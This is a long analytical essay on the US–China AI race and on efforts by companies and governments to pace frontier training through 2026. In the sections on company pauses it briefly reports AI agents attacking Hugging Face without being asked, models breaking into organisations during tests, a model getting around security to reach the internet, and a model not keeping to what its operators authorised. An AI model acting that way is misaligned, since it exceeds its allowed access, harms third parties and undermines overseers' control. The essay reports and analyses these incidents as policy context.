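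Since then, American policy has been less consistent than its rhetoric. President Trump's administration spoke of global dominance but allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not always acted as if it were in a race. A November 2026 rule then dealt with data centres in third countries, where Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them.

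A shortage of chips would hurt Chinese companies whatever reason Washington gave, so Beijing would probably respond to the controls even if no American had spoken of a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. The self-fulfilling account explains this only if the race story caused the controls or made Beijing see them as more hostile than it otherwise would have. The 2022 decision offers some evidence that the story caused the controls. To tell whether it also changed how Beijing saw them, we would need to know how Chinese leaders discussed them in private.

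In September 2026, the United States accused China of copying American models, which China denied. A developer can copy a model by stealing its weights or by distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers to huge numbers of questions. In January 2025, OpenAI had said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models.

If Chinese companies rely on copying American laboratories, then those laboratories also speed up their Chinese competitors when they speed up to stay ahead, and much of the Chinese progress that alarms Washington came from American work. That would be a reason to improve security, and it would weaken the case for racing. If the accusation is false or exaggerated, Washington has mistaken Chinese skill for theft, and Beijing has another reason to think that Americans will not accept fair competition.

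### The Manhattan Project and the missile gap

The United States began to build an atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Their fear was reasonable in 1939, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin the previous December. But by 1942 the German authorities had decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the work small. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved.

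The Manhattan Project carried on. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the laboratory at Los Alamos the following month because he thought the reason for the bomb had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. It was still at war with Japan, was thinking about a future rivalry with the Soviet Union, and had spent nearly $2 billion. The aim had begun to shift long before Strasbourg. In May 1943, the committee overseeing the project discussed the Japanese fleet as a target.

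The American bomb project outlasted the fear of a German bomb that had started it, and it created a second race when Stalin greatly accelerated the Soviet programme after Hiroshima. The original race was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because American fear did not make Germany build a bomb.

The missile gap is a closer match. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting about their production. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, with the help of new satellite photographs, American analysts reduced their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still more than the true number of about four.

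The United States already had more missiles than that, yet it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and overtook the American total in about 1970. McNamara, who had helped decide the size of the American force as Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal with more accurate information about Soviet plans.

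False belief in a missile gap helped to start the American build-up, but domestic politics helped to keep it going after the belief had collapsed. Officials settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the gap did not exist. The Air Force had wanted many more, and Kennedy could not easily tell voters that he had been wrong. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to arm, including its retreat over Cuba in 1962.

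Satellite photographs were able to disprove the missile gap because the dispute was about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. The dispute about China and AGI is mostly about what Chinese leaders want, which photographs cannot settle. An exaggerated belief about AI could therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did.

### Who gains from the story

The later history of the missile gap suggests a third explanation for the AI race, which is that companies and politicians promote it because they benefit from it. They want public contracts, investment or freedom from regulation, and they can argue for any of these by pointing to a dangerous rival abroad.

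Transformer gives many examples of people in the AI industry invoking competition with China. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Scale AI's chief executive warned Congress about Chinese spending on military AI, and his company won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million in 2022. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the need to beat it as a reason to let developers train models on copyrighted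 material.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that companies benefit from seeming too strategically important to fail. A government that sees its AI firms as national assets in a contest with China will be reluctant to break them up, regulate them heavily or let them go bankrupt.

People who profit from a claim may still believe it. In his 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He then started an investment fund that buys shares in energy, chips and data centres, and it now manages more than $1.5 billion. He may have written the essay to make money, or he may have invested in what he already believed would happen. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is a foundation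 that previously supported some of the institutes behind the Biden administration's China strategy.

To separate the explanations, one has to look for situations in which they lead to different expectations.

| What happens | If material competition drives the race | If the belief drives it | If domestic interests drive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The capability gap changes** | Government policy changes with it | Policy changes only if leaders come to see the rival differently | Companies quote whichever figure helps them |
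| **Good evidence shows that China is not seeking AGI** | Little changes, because China could start later | American policy softens | The same people find another argument against regulation |
| **American leaders drop the language of a race** | China carries on as before | Chinese officials gradually become less suspicious | Companies find it harder to resist rules at home |
| **Historians read the officials' private records** | They find discussion of chips and capabilities | They find discussion of the rival's words and intentions | They find discussion of donors, jobs and elections |

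Companies' views on export controls are partial evidence that commercial interest influences what they say the race requires, even where it did not create the rivalry. Anthropic wants tight controls on chips for China. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called such controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each presents its policy as the way to stay ahead, but Nvidia's would also increase its sales.

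Anthropic's position is harder to explain by self-interest alone. In September 2025 it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A company that merely found the race story useful would have been more likely to keep those customers. However, the policy also had a commercial benefit, because it made it harder for Chinese rivals to learn from Anthropic's models.

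The change from Biden to Trump offers another test of whether belief in a race to AGI drives American policy. Biden's officials thought that AGI might be close and that the first country to build it would dominate. Several of Trump's advisers rejected that view, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If the belief had been driving policy, talk of a race should have faded when the sceptics took over. Instead the administration kept talking about a race but changed what counted as winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which requires selling as much of it as possible.

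This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one false belief about China's plans sustains the race. A realist can say that the underlying rivalry remained, so a new administration found a new way to compete. Defenders of the domestic-interest explanation can point out that Trump's advisers had close ties to investors and companies that wanted more sales and less regulation. Both explanations fit, and both may be true.

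Off-the-record conversations suggest that US officials sincerely feared China getting ahead, at least under Biden. Axios journalists who spoke to his senior officials in January 2025 reported that every conversation came back to China, and that the officials had calculated every move to keep it from getting ahead. The officials may still have been choosing their words, but they had little reason to invent a fear for reporters who could not name them. If their fear was genuine, exposing the companies' motives would not have been enough to change their policy. They would also have needed convincing evidence about China's plans and some assurance that those plans would not change after 2025.

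## Have norms among AI developers changed how they train models?

In the United States, companies decide when to begin a training run. A norm among them could therefore restrain frontier training even if the American and Chinese governments continued to distrust each other. Some conditions favour such a norm. Few companies train frontier models, their researchers often move from one to another, and the American companies share a government that could enforce an agreement. But they also compete for customers and investors, and a company that delays training may lose both.

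### How a norm could slow a company down

A company may adopt a safety practice to protect its reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him that a particular practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. A rival may therefore adopt a practice it doesn't believe in because its staff or customers value it.

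Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, thinks this is a bad trade in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. He considers those practices inadequate anyway. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits value.

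A norm may also assure a company that its rivals will hold back. That assurance is enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the others do. But companies must be able to tell whether their rivals are following the norm, and a general promise to take safety seriously is too vague for that.

Developers might also come to believe that a responsible company doesn't train a powerful model without certain safeguards, just as it doesn't sell an untested drug. A company that held back despite having much to lose, when no accident or court order had forced it to, would be evidence of this change.

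A voluntary practice can become a model for law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as some had been doing since 2023.

### What companies promised before 2026

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within nine months.

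Governments then tried to spread the practice to more companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This was a promise to limit training, but each company set its own level, and nobody could penalise a company for exceeding it. In a statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the commitments but said that governments needed to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans.

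*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on eight commitments that the Biden administration began collecting in July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero shows a lack of disclosure but not necessarily a lack of security, because a company may guard its weights well without saying so.

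*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices in all 12 frameworks would have reached 52%. Publishing a framework had become more common, but hardly any company had stated what capabilities would make it pause development, so the promise to stop mostly remained too vague to check.

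The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked a panel of experts to grade seven companies in the summer of 2025. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe that threatens humanity. All three studies rely largely on what companies disclose, so they cannot show whether a company changed a training run because of a promise.

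Anthropic dropped the clearest promise of all, its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is strong evidence for realists, because Anthropic had done the most to establish the norm and abandoned its most demanding part when the competition was close. A defender could reply that Anthropic had merely made its restraint depend on what others did, which is sensible in a stag hunt. But rivals could also infer from the change that Anthropic might carry on without adequate safeguards if they were close behind, which gave them less reason to hold back.

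### From an employees' statement to a White House accord

Four months later, Anthropic was arguing for a pause that companies would take together. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June on a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute. They wanted to give safety research and social institutions time to catch up with AI. They also wanted laboratories to be able to verify that rivals around the world had slowed down, so that nobody could secretly use the pause to get ahead.

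In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the American start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Without it, a researcher who would like to slow down may assume that researchers elsewhere would not. The signatures made it harder to assume this about senior scientists at rival companies, though the signatories could not commit their employers.

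Signing the statement required very little of the signatories. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported complaints that they were showing off their virtue, naive about China, and asking Washington to stop work that their own companies could stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI had anticipated the last complaint in a comment on the statement, writing that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

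Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for more on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in July, OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Without being asked to, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

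He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises.
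2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and would have to find ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. It did not promise to stop or delay any training run, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting progress.

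His rivals responded within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). These endorsements were striking after years of feuding, but none of the three leaders said how much their companies would slow down.

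Pressure from staff may have influenced the timing. The same ABC report, by the Associated Press, says the agreement followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI threatened humanity. This fits Amodei's account of how reputation works, except that the pressure came from someone leaving Anthropic rather than someone choosing it.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits what a company can train.

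Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. If so, one company's practice became an expectation for the whole industry in 17 days, which is very fast for a norm. One reason for the speed is that a company can admit an auditor without giving up a model or losing training time.

Even giving evaluators access has proved harder than promising it. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators, but Mowshowitz says that the laboratories have not given them full, employee-like access because the companies want to protect their intellectual property and find it expensive and annoying. This is a commercial version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

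### Who stopped training, and why

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026. OpenAI described its summer measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on preparing its GPT-6 Astra model, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
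| **Anthropic, summer** | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | A model had got around security and reached the internet |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | It had set a higher standard for security and alignment |

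The first three pauses followed failures of security or control. A company whose agents have attacked another firm needs to find out what went wrong, and must worry about lawsuits, investigators and customers. It would probably pause some work even if developers had never discussed pacing, just as a chemical plant closes after an explosion. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a norm can restrain a company when nothing has gone wrong.

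OpenAI's decisions to hold back were more than gestures. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what its operators had authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Talk of pacing may have made these decisions easier to defend to investors, but the incidents are enough to explain them.

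Anthropic's delay in November is the best evidence for the norm. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training from November to January to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how closely the model behaves as its developers intend. He emphasised that the decision was proactive, not a response to an incident or a credible fear of one (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company would wait longer if the improvements were inadequate in January.

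*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, where he calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month gap. But Anthropic continued smaller research projects on capabilities during the pause, and *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) says that Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

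Anthropic also reassigned staff, which is harder to reverse than a postponement. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams working on pre-training, reinforcement learning and running the models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun requiring the most sensitive training to run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

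The company will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. The wait gives researchers time to study a model before using it to help build its successor. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. If a company finished such a model every ten weeks, a 14-day rule would keep each one out of capabilities research for a fifth of the time before the next was finished. A 60-day rule would keep it out for most of that time, and a 90-day rule for all of it.

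Self-interest could explain part of the delay. Better security makes it harder for competitors to steal the weights, which Anthropic would want even if it cared nothing about safety. The company had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and a safety scandal soon afterwards would have been expensive. Control of Congress was also about to change, so lawmakers who favoured regulation would soon be judging the company's conduct. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a report on a Bulgarian news site. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much harm, although other news may have moved the price.

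Anthropic could have had these motives and a sincere one too. A company that wanted only better security could have worked on it while training went ahead, as companies normally do. Anthropic instead delayed training in a close race, though no law or accident forced it to, which is what one would expect if its idea of responsible development had changed. This is still only one case, and it depends on Anthropic's own statement that it would otherwise have started in November.

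The delay also did not lead to a round of similar ones. OpenAI published a proposal for shared limits a few hours later but did not announce a new delay of its own. Actualno reports that both companies had kept releasing their most advanced models since September and had said they meant to slow this work, not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed training their successor. Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day after it signed the White House accord (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

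The new models released in November show that customers saw no break in the supply of stronger models, but they don't prove that nobody slowed training that month, because those models had already been trained. Any rival that wanted to match Anthropic's delay would also have had to announce its own, since a secret delay gives nobody assurance.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

OpenAI's proposal addresses assurance more directly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman added that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far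 beyond their understanding.

They argued that without shared standards, more cautious companies would be at a disadvantage. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company in a stag hunt, willing to cooperate if it knew the others would, would make this complaint, but so would a company that wanted an excuse not to slow down until everybody else did.

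The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had explained it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

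Here each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm, which developers normally use. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that gave each a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of OpenAI's published scores. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it called transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. After an upgrade, a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but says OpenAI does not know what they will be, so he wants a limit in place before companies get there. Developers would agree not to cross it until they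 had reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

A number is easier to agree on than a word like "dangerous", but the perplexity score has several weaknesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's head of AI thinks scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. A score depends on the text used for the test and on how a company divides it. A company that splits words into smaller pieces will usually get a lower (better) score with an equally good model, because the later pieces of a word are easy to guess. Companies could solve part of this problem by testing every model on the same hidden text and measuring the model's errors per character.

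A harder problem is that perplexity mainly measures the result of pre-training. Reinforcement learning and better software can make a pre-trained model much more useful, and more dangerous, without improving its predictions. A company could stay within the limit and still build a model that is far better at hacking. OpenAI says it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. That would help, but it would also bring back some of the disagreement that a single number was meant to avoid.

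Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) found no reported response from other laboratories to Pachocki's proposal. OpenAI's published scores show competitors how far it has got. Publishing them was a small sacrifice compared with stopping a training run, but it gave rivals the kind of information they would need before any limit could work.

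### Antitrust law

Amodei and Altman disagree about how much companies can do by themselves. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Altman told reporters that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to delay their products or limit their output is a textbook example, and a good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was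 dangerous.

Altman is right that a company may pause alone, as Anthropic did. Companies may also announce their plans, watch each other and draw their own conclusions. They may jointly ask the government for a law, as the July signatories did. Rivals would reassure each other most by agreeing to hold back particular training runs, but that agreement is also the riskiest under antitrust law.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways AI developers could coordinate pauses. In each, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, the others pause related work, and they resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

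- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause together.
- All of them hire the same auditor, and pause if any one model fails.
- The law requires them to test their models and to pause.

The first version gives little assurance, and the second risks an antitrust case. A shared auditor could keep competitors from exchanging secrets directly, but their agreement to stop could still raise antitrust problems. Only a legal duty both removes the antitrust problem and binds companies that would prefer not to take part. The companies already have an authority above them, and its existing rules discourage the agreement, so the lack of such an authority is not the obstacle to cooperation in this case.

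### Regulatory capture and dissent within the industry

Since 2025, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. On the night Amodei's September essay came out, Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was an attempt at regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

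Anthropic's delay, announced 11 weeks later, partly met this challenge, but a company can make a sacrifice and still want rules that favour it. Critics found new evidence in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News, citing Semafor, says that one of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

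The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture because, he argues, capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and mostly distrust the industry. The rules Amodei wants would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so they would restrict Anthropic before most of its competitors. But a company trying to catch up would have to meet the same standards with less money. Laws can exempt smaller firms, such as those with annual revenue below $500 million, but Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden.

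Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. This example supports his view if each company can judge its own models well and bears the consequences of its mistakes. It does not address the worry that a careful company will lose to a careless one, or that one company's uncontrolled system could harm everybody. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, so the norm had some support inside the company even though Zuckerberg had not accepted it.

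Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said at a conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He claimed that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Huang argued that AI would be safer if developers worked in the open, as medical researchers do, rather than in secret. Openness lets more people find faults, but a developer cannot recall published weights to fix a serious one. Huang's position on openness, like his position on export controls, is also good for Nvidia's sales.

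### Why the companies ask for a law

The companies do not claim that voluntary restraint is enough. Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He proposed that the law require risk assessments before both training and release, independent tests, and embedded evaluators. Under his proposal, authorities could block the training of a model that lacked safeguards appropriate to its capabilities. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

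Amodei's position on regulation has changed. In an earlier essay, which Lawfare discusses, he advised governments to "intervene as surgically as possible". By November he wanted an authority that could stop a training run at his own company. Calling for a law carries little risk while Congress is unlikely to pass one, but it makes the law harder to oppose later.

Others think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence, responded that "Laws are better" than blog posts. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but expects companies to find ways around them. He says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy. If a company can meet a legal duty with a document that does not guide its work, making a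 norm law will change little unless inspectors can see what happens during training.

An American law would also leave Chinese companies free to continue. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, because projects connected to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. He puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead, so by his reasoning American companies could delay only a few more times by that long unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

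## Have governments moved towards binding rules?

American companies could slow down for longer if Chinese companies did too, but they would need their government to negotiate that with China. Governments have been meeting about frontier AI since 2023, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents. By early December, none of these meetings had produced a binding limit on training. A norm can form before a treaty does, so it also matters whether governments have begun to expect restraint from one another.

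### Summits and the United Nations

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU promised to identify thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks if nobody took precautions. A limit on training would need a threshold of this kind. China did not sign the Seoul statement, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds.

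The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, and the American vice president, J. D. Vance, warned in his speech there against excessive regulation. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, while the fourth, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit and dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI.

Realists would say that governments expressed concern as long as they gave up nothing by doing so. They can also point to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, which made the American lead look smaller just before the Paris summit. But the United States, which had signed at Bletchley, probably refused in Paris mainly because it had elected a new president. Structural realism leaves out domestic politics, and Wendt said that his own theory would be weaker if domestic politics were the main source of states'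 identities.

The United Nations has involved far more countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI. It also created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. Even so, the United States opposed it, and when the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

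A constructivist might compare the panel to the strategists who persuaded both superpowers that missile defences were dangerous. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council in September that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". A single overconfident government can start a race, so the panel would remove one cause of a race if it convinced both governments of the same estimate of the danger. But the strategists of the 1960s advised their own government, and Washington has less reason to trust a UN panel that it voted against. A realist would not expect Washington to give up a lead on the panel's advice.

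Campaigners asked for much more. In September 2025 over 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning things that no system may do or that nobody may build. The organisers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can improve themselves without human permission. Banning such self-improving systems would restrict development directly. The campaigners also wanted robust enforcement, which would require a way to check compliance. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, they are norm entrepreneurs trying to establish a norm. A month before their deadline, the governments whose laboratories they wanted to restrain had not agreed to any such red lines, as a realist would have predicted.

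President Biden and Xi Jinping had already come close to agreeing on one of these red lines. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not legally binding and did not cover AI training. Neither side could verify the other's compliance without access to its nuclear command system, which no government would allow. A realist would say that the leaders gave up nothing, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The states that banned gas shells in 1899 gave up just as little, but opponents of gas could still appeal to the ban later.

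### The agreement of September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round before Biden left office. The subject came up again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026) reported that the two countries planned to work together.

In September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Roytburg reports that Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Officials also discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

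Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. His administration seems to have distinguished between rules made by an international body and an arrangement with one rival that it could abandon at any time.

Each government published its own account of the result. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists AI seventh, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The American account is a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (The White House, 2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's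 passage on AI.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Incidents** | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

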